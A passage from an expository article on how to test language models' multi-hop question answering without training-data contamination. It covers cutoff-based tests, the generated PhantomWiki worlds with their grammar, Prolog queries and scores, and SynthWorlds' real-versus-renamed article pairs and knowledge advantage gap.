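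DyVal gives a model no articles to search or read, so it cannot replace a test of multi-step question answering. It also does not protect against training on problems from the same generator. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on DyVal problems and reported better results on six existing benchmarks, which suggests that some of what the models learned was useful beyond DyVal.

### Why recent does not mean unseen

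Tests that rely on new facts work only while those facts are newer than the model's training data. Li and colleagues had to leave Llama 2 out of their experiments because its developers reported using data from July 2023, the month of the test. AntiLeakBench's newest facts date from the summer of 2024. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) tested eight models with stated cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026, so Messi's move to Miami is no longer new to any of them. Its own 25 data-analysis tasks come from biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026, and they too will stop working as a test of new facts once models are trained on data from that period.

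An outdated test can considerably overstate a model's ability. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) asked models to forecast events whose outcomes were already known. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.7% when questions that opened before its cutoff were excluded. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so recall may not explain the whole difference.

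#### Guessing new facts from old ones

Real facts follow patterns even when they are new, so a model can sometimes guess them. One AntiLeakBench question asks for the citizenship of the head coach of the team that Marquez Valdes-Scantling, an American football player, plays for. The answer is the United States, which a model could guess from the sport without knowing the team or the coach.

Scientific findings can be predictable too. BioStudyBench gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers from after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that weren't null results, perhaps because researchers tend to look for effects they have reason to expect. Before choosing its 25 tasks, BioStudyBench dropped findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted, but the eight models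 still passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without any data. Models without search correctly answered 53% to 67% of the WorldReasoner questions that opened after their cutoffs. Some of that is luck, since a question such as "Will ChatGPT reach 1 billion users?" has only two possible answers.

A closed-book run can't separate such guesses from leaked answers, because nobody knows what the guessing rate for real facts should be.

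#### What a stated cutoff leaves out

Some developers don't publish a cutoff, so AntiLeakBench relies on estimates for three of its twelve models. Published dates can also be inconsistent. AntiLeakBench gives GPT-4o's cutoff as December 2023, while WorldReasoner gives it as October 2023. Li, Karim and Gensbigler warn that a stated cutoff doesn't rule out earlier exposure to a study, including through additional training after the main run. Publication dates can also mislead, so they excluded 95 candidate studies whose preprints had appeared earlier.

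In AntiLeakBench, some models' performance began to drop on facts from before their stated cutoffs, probably because text about an event takes months to accumulate online. The cutoff date therefore doesn't cleanly separate what a model knows from what it doesn't, since the model may know some later facts and lack many earlier ones.

#### Do falling scores reveal contamination?

Testers have often used a model's training cutoff to detect contamination. If the model does worse on questions from after the cutoff, they infer that it had seen the earlier ones. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined this inference in *Test of Time*, using mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. A language model wrote 1,643 multi-step questions from theorems in the papers, and eight models with different cutoffs answered them. On average, their scores rose by 2.2 percentage points after the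 cutoffs (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers, and the drop mostly appeared. It was small, between 0.7 and 2.3 points for the three models tested when another model judged the answers. On an earlier collection of mathematics papers, it was between 3.5 and 5.3 points. Rewriting also reduced drops on other tests. The known score drops after cutoffs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, largely disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. In multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia, rewording reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0 and changed GPT-4's drop of 1.0 to a gain of 2.8.

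In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers from those data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's handling of each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions that a language model had written from the same papers.

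Zhang and colleagues stress that the lack of a drop in scores doesn't rule out contamination. Changes in question difficulty, for instance, could hide a drop. They suspect that newer papers may have yielded easier questions, which would also explain the puzzling rise after the cutoffs. The flat scores also have a more favourable interpretation. If a model has read a paper and still does no better on questions about it, the overlap did little to inflate its score, so turning a known text into a multi-step question removed much of the advantage of having seen it. A tester can't determine which explanation is right from the scores alone, because the tester doesn't know what the model has read or how hard the questions would be for a model that hadn't read it.

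## February 2025: PhantomWiki generates a world for each test

Zhang and colleagues could not explain their flat scores because they did not know what text each model had been trained on. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing every fact after the model's training has ended. Gong and colleagues at Cornell and Cambridge released PhantomWiki for this purpose in February 2025 and presented it that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The program generates a small fictional society, an encyclopedia article about each member, and questions that link the articles. It uses no language model, so a new test costs almost nothing.

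### Building the world

The generator starts from a seed and a number of people, and works in five steps:

1. It builds family trees. It repeatedly picks a person and adds a parent or a child, within limits on the number of children and generations, until the world has enough people. The script that Gong and colleagues provide for a world of 5,000 creates 100 families of 50.
2. It draws friendships. Every pair of people has the same small chance of being friends, which the tester usually sets through the average number of friends per person. Mathematicians call the result an Erdős–Rényi random graph.
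3. It assigns names and birth dates. The first name depends on the person's gender and the surname on the family, from a pool of 15 million full names. The dates fit the family tree, so nobody is older than their own parents.
4. It gives each person a job and a hobby, drawn evenly from more than 300 jobs and more than 600 hobbies.
5. It turns the facts about each person into an article of about 160 tokens (words or pieces of words), using fixed sentence templates.

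Because the articles come straight from these facts, they cannot contradict each other, but the prose is thin and repetitive. Gong and colleagues tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles but found factual errors in its versions, so they kept the templates.

On eight processor cores, PhantomWiki generates a world of 10,000 people and its questions in 21 seconds. A world of a million people, about half the number with Wikipedia biographies, takes just under four hours.

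### One question worked by hand

The prompts that Gong and colleagues gave their models include solved examples from a world of 25 people, which is small enough to search by hand. These are some of its facts:

- Alvaro Smock's hobby is biology. His friends are Dino Beltran, Gene Smock and Aida Wang.
- Dino's only sibling, Orlando Beltran, has no children.
- Gene's only sibling, Eli Smock, has no children.
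- Aida has two siblings. Barabara Beltran has no children, and Vicki Hackworth has two daughters and a son, Virgil.

Alvaro and his friend Dino were born 91 years apart, in 867 and 958, because the generator ignores age when it assigns friendships. A model therefore can't use people's ages to guess who their friends are.

#### The grammar

PhantomWiki makes its questions with a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing a symbol with text that may contain further symbols. Slightly simplified, two of the rules are:

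- QUESTION → Who is PERSON?
- PERSON → the RELATION of PERSON, *or* the person whose ATTRIBUTE is VALUE, *or* NAME

PERSON appears on both sides of the second rule, so the generator can apply that rule to its own output. "Who is PERSON?" becomes "Who is the RELATION of PERSON?", then "Who is the RELATION of the RELATION of PERSON?", and so on until the generator picks one of the other two options. If it stops after two relations and fills the slots with "nephew", "friend", "hobby" and "biology", the question is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is biology?"

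Other rules produce questions about attributes ("What is the job of the sister of David?") and counts ("How many brothers does David have?"). Gong and colleagues set the maximum depth of the grammar to 20, which gives exactly 50 templates. There are so few because templates differ only in the type of question, the number of nested relations, and whether the chain starts from a name or from an attribute such as a hobby. A question can nest at most eight relations, not including the one counted in a "how many" question.

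#### The query

Each time the generator adds a phrase to the question, it adds the matching condition to a query in Prolog, a programming language for logic:

| Phrase in the question | Condition in the query |
|---|---|
| the person whose hobby is biology | hobby(X1, "biology") |
| the friend of that person | friend(X1, X2) |
| the nephew of that friend | nephew(X2, Y) |

Prolog stores the same facts as the articles in a form such as friend("Alvaro Smock", "Aida Wang"). It finds every choice of X1, X2 and Y that satisfies all three conditions. Here X1 can only be Alvaro, and X2 can be any of his three friends.

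The third condition needs more work because the articles mention only immediate family. No article calls anyone a nephew. The program therefore includes a rule:

nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y).

This means that Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A, and A has a son Y. The word "nephew" in the question therefore requires two hops. For Dino and Gene, the first hop leads to a childless brother. For Aida, it leads to Barabara, who has no children, and to Vicki, whose son is Virgil. The answer is Virgil Hackworth, reached through the bridge entities Alvaro, Aida and Vicki.

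Other relations require even more hops. Finding a second cousin takes five, from a person to a parent, a grandparent, the grandparent's sibling, that sibling's child and finally that sibling's grandchild. Two questions from the same template can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. Gong and colleagues measure difficulty in reasoning steps, which account for both the depth of the nesting and the difficulty of each relation.

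A model that reads the articles also has to check the dead ends, since any of them might have led to another nephew. In this example, it has to read eight articles: one each for Alvaro, his three friends, and the friends' four siblings.

#### Are the answers always right?

Because Prolog searches exhaustively, the answer list includes everyone who satisfies the query. This is an advantage over questions written by people or language models, whose answer lists may omit valid answers.

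The answers still depend on the definitions in the rules. One solved example in the prompt defines an uncle as the brother of a parent. In ordinary English, Dino is also an uncle of Leslee Toombs, his wife's niece, but a model that named him would lose points. The prompts with solved examples explain several of these definitions, and the other prompts explain none.

The code can also contain mistakes. The file history of *phantom-wiki*, a set of ready-made worlds from the same Cornell laboratory (Kilian's Group), records a second fix for a bug that had produced nonsensical answers to counting questions. A program repeats this kind of error in every affected question, so checking a few examples from each template by hand should usually reveal it.

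### Could a world repeat?

The case for generated facts assumes that a new seed gives a new world. Gong and colleagues support this by counting the possible worlds. Any two people either are friends or aren't, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible friendship graphs is

2^(n(n − 1)/2).

Gong and colleagues give the growth rate more loosely, as 2^(n²). Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, so if all graphs were equally likely, identifying one would take 1,225 bits of information, each of which doubles the number of possibilities.

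They are far from equally likely, however. In most of the possible graphs, people have around 25 friends each, while in the printed articles from the 25-person world they have about three. If 50 people have three friends each on average, any given pair are friends with probability p = 3/49, or about 0.061. The usual outcome is that they aren't, so learning the outcome provides little information:

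H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.332 bits per pair.

Over 1,225 pairs, this comes to about 407 bits, a third of the maximum. That is still ample. The chance that two independent draws give the same graph is

(p² + (1 − p)²)^1225,

or about 1 in 10⁶⁵. Jobs and hobbies add more variety than the friendships do. With 300 jobs and 600 hobbies to choose from, they contribute over 17 bits per person, or about 870 bits for 50 people. No two testers who choose their seeds at random will ever get the same world by chance.

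#### Seeds that people reuse

Testers don't always choose their seeds at random. Researchers may reuse a seed to check each other's results, and the example commands in the project's instructions all use seed 1. Gong and colleagues have also published worlds of 50, 500 and 5,000 people for seeds 1, 2 and 3, and their evaluation script scores models on these public worlds by default. Those worlds form a static benchmark, and a tester who copies an example command may recreate one of them. Testers can guard against this by picking a long random seed and keeping it private until the test is over.

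The number of possible worlds also doesn't protect against training on the generator, because every world with these settings uses the same 50 question templates, article sentence patterns and rules for words like "nephew".

#### The missing experiment

Gong and colleagues describe PhantomWiki as resistant to contamination, but they leave both an empirical test and a formal proof of this claim to future work. The test would involve training a model on one world, then checking whether it does better on that world than on a new one.

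Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *PhantomEnvironments*. They trained small open models on about 55,000 questions to search a PhantomWiki world of 1,000 people. They then compared the models' scores on further questions about that world with their scores on a new world of the same size. The scores matched at every number of hops, so prior exposure to the facts gave no visible advantage.

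This is encouraging, but this training was unlikely to make the models memorise much. They saw each question only once, could look up every fact, and were not trained to reproduce the articles. A model that saw the same articles many times during pre-training might memorise more. The comparison also can't detect the benefit of training on the generator, because that would raise the scores on both worlds.

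### Scores in early 2025

Gong and colleagues generated worlds of 50 to 10,000 people, with three seeds for each size. Each world had 500 questions, ten from each template. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller open model trained on written reasoning. The models received the articles in one of three ways:

- **All articles.** The prompt contained the whole encyclopedia, either with the question alone or with solved examples that reasoned step by step.
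- **One search.** A search system compared the question with every article and put the four most similar ones into the prompt, again with or without solved examples.
- **Search tools.** The model could open an article by its title or list the articles that contained a given word. It alternated between reasoning and tool use for up to 50 steps, a method known as ReAct.

The table shows average F1 for three world sizes. The results for all articles were obtained with solved examples, and the results for one search without them.

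| Articles supplied by | Model | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | GPT-4o | 50.7 | 41.0 | too long |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 48.4 | 26.0 | too long |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6 | 25.2 | too long |
| | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 52.4 | 19.7 | too long |
| One search | GPT-4o | 20.5 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 17.6 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
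| | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 16.9 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Search tools | GPT-4o | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8 | 35.6 | 30.9 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30.9 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

To save money, Gong and colleagues ran GPT-4o on only one seed in most settings, so small differences between its scores and those of other models mean little. For the other models, the standard error across seeds was at most three points.

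In the smallest world, every model did best with all the articles in the prompt. In that setup, the solved examples raised GPT-4o's score from 27.2 to 50.7 and Llama's from 25.6 to 48.4, probably because they encouraged the models to write out the chain and showed how to interpret words like "cousin". DeepSeek-R1-32B, which writes out its reasoning anyway, gained less, from 42.4 to 52.4.

With 500 people, the same method worked less well, although every fact was still in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1-32B's score fell by more than half. The models apparently had trouble finding a few relevant sentences among tens of thousands of tokens.

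A single search did badly even in the smallest world because it misses articles about bridge entities. In the nephew example, the word "biology" leads to Alvaro's article but not to Vicki's. A full check also requires eight articles, and the search returns four.

Search tools let the model look up each person as it learns their name. In the example, it would search for "biology", open Alvaro's article, then open those of his friends and their siblings. GPT-4o lost less than two points when the world grew from 50 people to 5,000. DeepSeek-R1-32B was an exception with very low scores, which Gong and colleagues attribute to poor use of the tools. A limit of 4,096 tokens per output may also have cut off some of its long reasoning.

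#### Larger worlds also make longer questions

Gong and colleagues use the number of people to vary the difficulty of retrieval, and the number of reasoning steps to vary the difficulty of reasoning. The two are not fully separate, because half of the 50 templates start from an attribute instead of a name. Usually only one person has a given hobby in a world of 50 people, but about eight share it in a world of 5,000, and the model has to follow the chain from each of them. If each of the eight has three friends, a model asked about those friends' nephews has to read up to 32 articles before it reaches any of the friends' siblings.

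So some of the decline in larger worlds comes from the extra work these questions require. That work also brings the model closer to the limit of 50 tool steps, although Gong and colleagues considered 50 enough for almost all questions. A tester who wants to isolate retrieval could compare only questions that start from a name, or only those with a single answer.

#### Scores by number of steps

In the 50-person worlds, questions with more steps were harder for every model and method. With all the articles or with search tools, the models scored close to 100 on the easiest questions. Scores then fell steeply when the models had all the articles but no solved examples, except for DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose scores fell more gradually. Scores approached zero at about 15 steps with all the articles and at five with a single search. With a single search, the models could reliably answer only one-step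 questions, such as "Who is the friend of David?"

An average F1 of 50 therefore combines results from short questions, which the model nearly always got right, and long ones, which it almost never did. Adding long templates would lower the average even if the model stayed the same, so two PhantomWiki averages are comparable only if the settings match.

### Why scores fall with each hop

A simple model accounts for much of the decline. Suppose that a language model gets each hop right with probability q, that its errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. A question with d hops then has an expected score of

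q × q × … × q = q^d.

Small errors add up quickly under this formula:

| Success per hop (q) | 1 hop | 5 hops | 10 hops | 15 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 4% |

Models with q = 0.99 and q = 0.95 score almost the same on one-hop questions, but at 15 hops the first scores nearly twice as high as the second. This is a good reason to use long chains, even though few people would ask questions that need them.

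But no single value of q fits the PhantomWiki results. If q were constant, a model that scores close to 100 on one-hop questions should still do well at 15 hops. A score near zero at 15 hops would require a q of about 0.8 or lower, and the model would then fail at least a fifth of the one-hop questions. The models must therefore have become less reliable per hop as the chains grew.

Figures for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, show the same thing on much shorter chains. In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025), the model reasoned in writing and averaged an F1 of 0.96 on one hop, 0.81 on two and 0.63 on three. With q = 0.96, the formula predicts 0.92 for two hops and 0.88 for three. The model scored 1.00 on both one and two hops when the text was 500 tokens long, but 0.87 on one hop when it was 10,000, so q depends on the length of the text as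 well as on the model.

The formula also treats a question as a single chain of hops, but Alvaro has three friends, and each one starts a separate branch. A model can overlook Orlando's article and still answer correctly, because Orlando has no children, but if it overlooks Vicki's, it misses the whole answer. When a question has several right answers, a model that misses one branch loses only part of the score.

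An error doesn't always make the answer wrong. A model using search tools may try again after requesting an article that doesn't exist. In a counting question, it can follow the chain to the wrong person and still give the right number, since many people have no brothers or just one. This keeps scores on long counting questions from falling as low as the formula predicts. But with a single search, missing articles make the score collapse after the first hop.

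### Newer models

GPT-4o and the other models in the 2025 experiment are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The 2026 PhantomWiki results come from small open models trained on the generator's questions, so they are a poor guide to how the leading models would score.

They do support some of the earlier findings. When Kabra and colleagues moved their trained search agents from an unseen world of 1,000 people to one of 10,000, scores fell only slightly, much as GPT-4o's scores had when it used search tools. The Qwen2.5 models also learned to increase their searches roughly in proportion to the number of hops in a question.

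Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, used a cleaner measure of difficulty. They kept only immediate family and friends, so that each relation took one hop, and removed the counting questions. Answering a question of difficulty d, from 1 to 9, then requires reading exactly d articles. On held-out worlds of 25 people, training improved the two Qwen3 models they examined at every difficulty, including levels absent from the training questions. The simplified setup would also suit a test of the q^d formula, since it rules out correct counts reached by luck and relations that take several hops.

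For a stronger model from 2026, the nearest comparison comes from the static benchmark MuSiQue. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an F1 of 50.3 on four-hop questions with ReAct, the method Gong and colleagues used for their search tools, and 62.2 with a method that keeps a record of confirmed facts. Four-hop questions could evidently still trouble a capable model, although some of the lost points may come from ambiguous questions or strict scoring, which are less of a problem when a program generates the answers.

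The 2025 settings may be too easy for the best current models. A model that got 99.5% of hops right would still score about 93% at 15 hops if the q^d formula held. Testers can use deeper questions and larger worlds, but that may not be enough if the model can run code, because it could write a short program to turn the templated sentences back into facts and then find the answer with a query much like the generator's own.

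## October 2025: SynthWorlds pairs a real world with a renamed one

When a model fails a PhantomWiki question, the tester can't tell whether the chain was too hard or the model lacked background knowledge it normally relies on, such as which country a city is in. When the model succeeds, the tester doesn't learn how much such knowledge would have helped. To find out, the tester needs a second set of equally hard questions about things the model knows.

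CofCA's main comparison lacked such a matching set. In October 2025, Gu and colleagues at the University of Washington, Stanford, EPFL and Google released SynthWorlds, which contains the same facts twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. They presented it in 2026 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference.

### From one set of facts to two sets of articles

The facts come from Wikidata. The program turns them into two worlds in six steps:

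1. It selects a connected group of entities and the facts that link them.
2. It gives every named entity an invented name.
3. It adds 39 years to every date.
4. A language model, GPT-5-mini, writes a short encyclopedia article about each entity from the renamed facts.
5. The same model tags the entities in the article with their Wikidata numbers, then restores the real names and dates and leaves the other words alone.
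6. The program discards any pair of articles that fails its checks, for example because the two versions differ too much in wording.

This produced 6,290 pairs of articles containing 161,000 facts. In one pair, the science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974. Both men began their careers 20 years after birth.

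The program writes the invented version first because a model knows nothing about an invented country and has to keep to the facts in the prompt. If it were writing about Austria, it might add something it knows about Vienna. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the finished articles and found that the articles expressed 98.8% of them, with no contradictions. The language models cost $372 for the whole project, including the questions.

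#### Choosing a varied set of facts

Wikidata contains far more facts about some relations than others, and a random sample would mostly consist of common ones such as location. The program therefore picks relation r for an entity with probability

P(r) = n_r^0.4 / Σ n_k^0.4,

where n_r is the number of available facts with that relation and the sum covers all the entity's relations. Suppose a city has 100 facts about location and one about its namesake. A purely random choice would pick the namesake 1% of the time. The formula raises this to 1 / (100^0.4 + 1), or about 14%. After 11 rounds of adding neighbours, the program keeps only entities with at least 19 links to others in the group.

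#### Names that fit the facts

Careless renaming can produce nonsense, such as a person born in another person. SynthWorlds uses type-consistent renaming, in which an invented name must suit the kind of thing it refers to. The Nile River can become the Lora River but not the Lora Pavilion. GPT-4o mini proposed the names after seeing only each entity's type, such as "city". Hiding the real names avoids replacements like "Torioka" for Tokyo, which would still suggest Japan.

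Some names also derive from others. If Vancouver becomes Metronis, George Vancouver needs a matching surname, such as Altheon Metronis. The program treats two names as related if one contains the other and a fact links the two entities. It renames the shorter one first and includes the new name in the prompt for the longer one.

General knowledge still applies in the renamed world. Words such as "actor" and "oxygen" stay the same, hospitals have doctors, and a parent's parent is a grandparent. Gu and colleagues left out populations and physical measurements, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest even under another name.

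The invented names are not always new. The article on the renamed Mumbai mentions a literary work called *The Midnight Library*, which is also the title of a bestselling 2020 novel. GPT-4o mini had instructions to avoid anything that already exists, but Tighidet and colleagues used a stronger safeguard for MemoReason by looking up each invented name on Wikipedia and the wider web.

### Composing the questions

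The program searches the facts for six patterns taken from MuSiQue. The simplest is a chain of two facts, as in "When did the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* receive a Hugo nomination for best short story?" In other patterns, two chains meet. One such question asks for an organization that employs a doctoral student of Johann Bernoulli and has Alexander Todd's doctoral advisor as a member. One chain runs through Daniel Bernoulli and the other through Robert Robinson, and both end at the Russian Academy of Sciences.

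For each fact in a pattern, GPT-5-mini writes a one-hop question in the renamed world:

- Where was Derek Veylan born? (Metronis)
- Who is the city of Metronis named after? (Altheon Metronis)

A second prompt marks Metronis as the bridge entity and asks for one question that combines the two without naming Metronis. The result is "Who is the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan was born?" The final wording must include the names at the start of each chain and leave out every bridge entity. The program then swaps in the real names, so Derek Veylan becomes Ryan Reynolds.

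Each fact in a question comes from a different article, so no single article is enough to answer it. Within a pattern, the program uses a fact or bridge entity at most five times. It also drops any question whose facts form part of a longer question.

A researcher checked 30 of the 1,200 question pairs and found them all clear and correctly matched, but at least one mistake seems to remain. A published real-world question asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the program failed to convert back. Such mistakes would make the real-world questions harder to answer from memory, which would make the measured effect of memory smaller.

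### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the knowledge advantage gap:

gap = score with real names − score with invented names.

A model given no documents may have learned in training that Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver. It then scores 100 on the real question and 0 on the one about Derek Veylan, so the gap for this pair is 100. If the model gets both articles and answers both versions correctly, the gap is 0.

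The gap for the whole test is the difference between the average scores. Without documents, GPT-5-mini averaged an F1 of 21.6 with real names and 0.2 with invented ones, a gap of 21.4. After one search for documents it averaged 49.8 and 24.4, a gap of 25.4. To measure how much the documents closed the gap, Gu and colleagues subtract the new gap from the old one:

21.4 − 25.4 = −4.0.

The negative result means that the gap grew, even though the search improved both scores.

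### Results with and without documents

Four models answered the questions closed-book and in three settings with documents. In the first, they received the results of one query to HippoRAG 2, a search system designed for multi-hop questions. In the second, they alternated between writing a reasoning step and searching, for up to ten rounds. In the third, they received every necessary article, plus enough irrelevant ones to make ten in total. The table shows F1 with real names, then with invented names, and the gap in brackets.

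| Setting | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 / 0.2 (21.4) | 19.4 / 0.6 (18.8) | 17.1 / 1.6 (15.5) | 21.6 / 1.8 (19.8) |
| One search | 49.8 / 24.4 (25.4) | 37.3 / 17.2 (20.1) | 41.0 / 20.2 (20.8) | 43.5 / 22.1 (21.5) |
| Repeated search | 54.3 / 38.1 (16.2) | 46.8 / 38.3 (8.5) | 30.7 / 18.4 (12.3) | 38.3 / 23.6 (14.7) |
| Right articles supplied | 88.1 / 90.1 (−2.0) | 75.4 / 80.3 (−4.9) | 66.4 / 76.7 (−10.3) | 73.6 / 82.8 (−9.2) |

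A single search widened the gap between real-world and renamed-world scores for every model. Repeated search narrowed it. GPT-5-mini and Gemini scored higher in both worlds, with larger gains in the renamed one. But gpt-oss-20b scored lower in both, and its gap shrank only because its real-world score fell further. Testers should therefore report both scores with the gap, since a small gap doesn't necessarily mean a model did well.

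When given the right articles, all four models did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one. GPT-5-mini scored two points higher on the invented version, which could be chance, but the differences for the other three models are larger than the margins of error. Gu and colleagues suggest that what a model remembers about real entities can distract it from the articles.

Word-level F1 may also favour invented names, because a real person often has several names. If the reference is "William I, German Emperor" and a model answers "Kaiser Wilhelm I", the two share only "I", so the model scores 29. The renamed emperor has only the name used in the articles. Questions about the real world can also have true answers that the articles don't mention, which only a model with outside knowledge would give.

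### Finding a way between pages

The second task resembles the game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The model gets a start page and a target page and can follow a link or go back, for up to 30 steps. The shortest route is typically five steps and never more than 11. The task has 1,000 pairs of pages, each available in both worlds. Gu and colleagues graded each pair's difficulty by calculating the average number of steps someone clicking at random would need, which ranged from 50 to 10 million.

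In one version of the task, the model sees only the names of the links on each page. In the other, it also reads the articles. The results cover the four models from the question-answering test and two versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2. The table shows the percentage of targets reached, again with real names first.

| Model | Links only | Links and articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 / 19.8 (31.0) | 52.3 / 30.6 (21.7) |
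| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 / 15.6 (20.5) | 41.5 / 28.0 (13.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 / 13.2 (15.4) | 31.5 / 22.4 (9.1) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 / 16.2 (23.7) | 45.6 / 30.3 (15.3) |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 45.3 / 17.4 (27.9) | 49.4 / 31.6 (17.8) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.6 / 16.2 (27.4) | 45.4 / 28.5 (16.9) |

The articles raised success by 9 to 14 points in the renamed world, but by less than 6 in the real one, where models already had some idea from the names where each link led. For example, one model looking for the page about the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels, although the model had not yet visited a page that mentioned Belgium.

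Gu and colleagues counted how often such outside entities appeared in the models' written reasoning. In the real world, when the models had only the links, these entities appeared in 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini's. When the models also had the articles, the figures fell to 35% and 15%. No such entities appeared in the renamed world.

The gap remained in navigation even when the model could read every page it visited, because it still had to guess what was on pages it had not opened, and real names help with those guesses.

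### How much of the gap comes from the search system?

The models' results when given the right articles suggest that they read renamed articles well, but the search did worse on renamed articles. For GPT-5-mini, the top five results of one search contained 56.1% of the necessary articles in the real world and 45.0% in the renamed one. Repeated search raised these figures to 58.9% and 52.2%. Gu and colleagues conclude that search quality is a main cause of the gap.

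A rough calculation suggests that the search finding fewer of the needed articles for the renamed questions explains only part of the gap. If every question needed two articles, and the search found each one independently at the average rate, it would find both for 0.561² ≈ 31% of the real questions and 0.450² ≈ 20% of the renamed ones. If GPT-5-mini answered those questions as well as it did with the right articles supplied, and failed all the others, it would score about 28 on the real questions and 18 on the renamed ones, a gap of about 10 points. The actual gap was 25.

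The rest probably comes from questions where the search misses an article. A model that never receives the page on Vancouver may still know the city's namesake, but it can't know the namesake of Metronis. GPT-5-mini scored 22 points above the estimate in the real world and only 6 above it in the renamed one. The estimate is crude because many questions need more than two articles, and a search that finds one may be more likely to find the next.

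Because the articles are paired, a tester could run every search in the real world, then give the model the renamed versions of the articles found. Both versions of a question would come with the same evidence, so any remaining gap would have to come from the model that answers.

#### Why a search might miss unfamiliar names

HippoRAG 2 uses a language model to extract facts from the articles when it builds its index, and this step may work less well with unfamiliar names. It also uses a dense retriever, a model that turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and finds passages whose numbers are close to the question's. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (2025) explains that these retrievers have difficulty with rare entities because they are built on language models, which have the same difficulty.

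Retrievers may also use remembered answers as clues. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer, with one giving the answer from a standard collection of facts and the other a plausible alternative. All eight retrievers scored the passage with the standard answer higher more often than not, and this tendency was stronger when that answer was more probable under the underlying model (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). The correlation was weaker but still present when the passage with the expected answer expressed the wrong relation.

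A retriever with this bias could rank passages about Vancouver higher from the question about Ryan Reynolds alone, but it would have no such clue for Derek Veylan. This is a plausible cause of the difference in SynthWorlds, but its retriever was not among the eight. Avigad and colleagues also tested only facts for which the model already favoured the standard answer.

Keyword search would be a useful comparison because it matches the words themselves and shouldn't depend much on whether a name is famous. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that keyword search greatly outperforms dense retrievers on simple questions about Wikidata entities. If keyword search gave similar results in both worlds, the dense retriever would be the likely cause of the difference.

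### Conflicting results when the documents are supplied

MemoReason also supplies the documents, but its results show the opposite effect. Two of its nine models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, were also tested in SynthWorlds, where they scored 10.3 and 9.2 points higher with invented names. In MemoReason, their accuracy was 3.1 and 3.4 points lower on the invented version, so the choice of models can't explain the conflict.

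The origin of the text might explain the difference between the MemoReason and SynthWorlds results. MemoReason's real documents come from Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen them in training. In SynthWorlds, both versions of each article were new, so only the names and facts could be familiar. Rewording alone also lowered models' scores in the CofCA experiments.

MemoReason also changes numbers, which SynthWorlds mostly leaves out. Tighidet and colleagues tested number and name changes separately, on questions whose answers stayed the same. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 4.5 points lower when only the numbers and dates changed, and 1.7 points lower when only the names changed, though the smaller drop could be chance. Olmo 3 7B Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.6 points lower with new numbers and dates and 3.8 points lower with new names, so neither kind of change explains the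 drop for every model.

The questions and scoring differ as well. MemoReason's questions require calculations and inferences about a single document, while those in SynthWorlds require models to connect plainly stated facts. Tighidet and colleagues had a language model accept answers that meant the same as the reference, so models lost no points for using alternative names for real people. The experiments suggest that invented names do little harm when a model only has to follow a chain of clear statements, but they don't show that this is true of every kind of reasoning about a text.

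### Could a model recognise a renamed entity?

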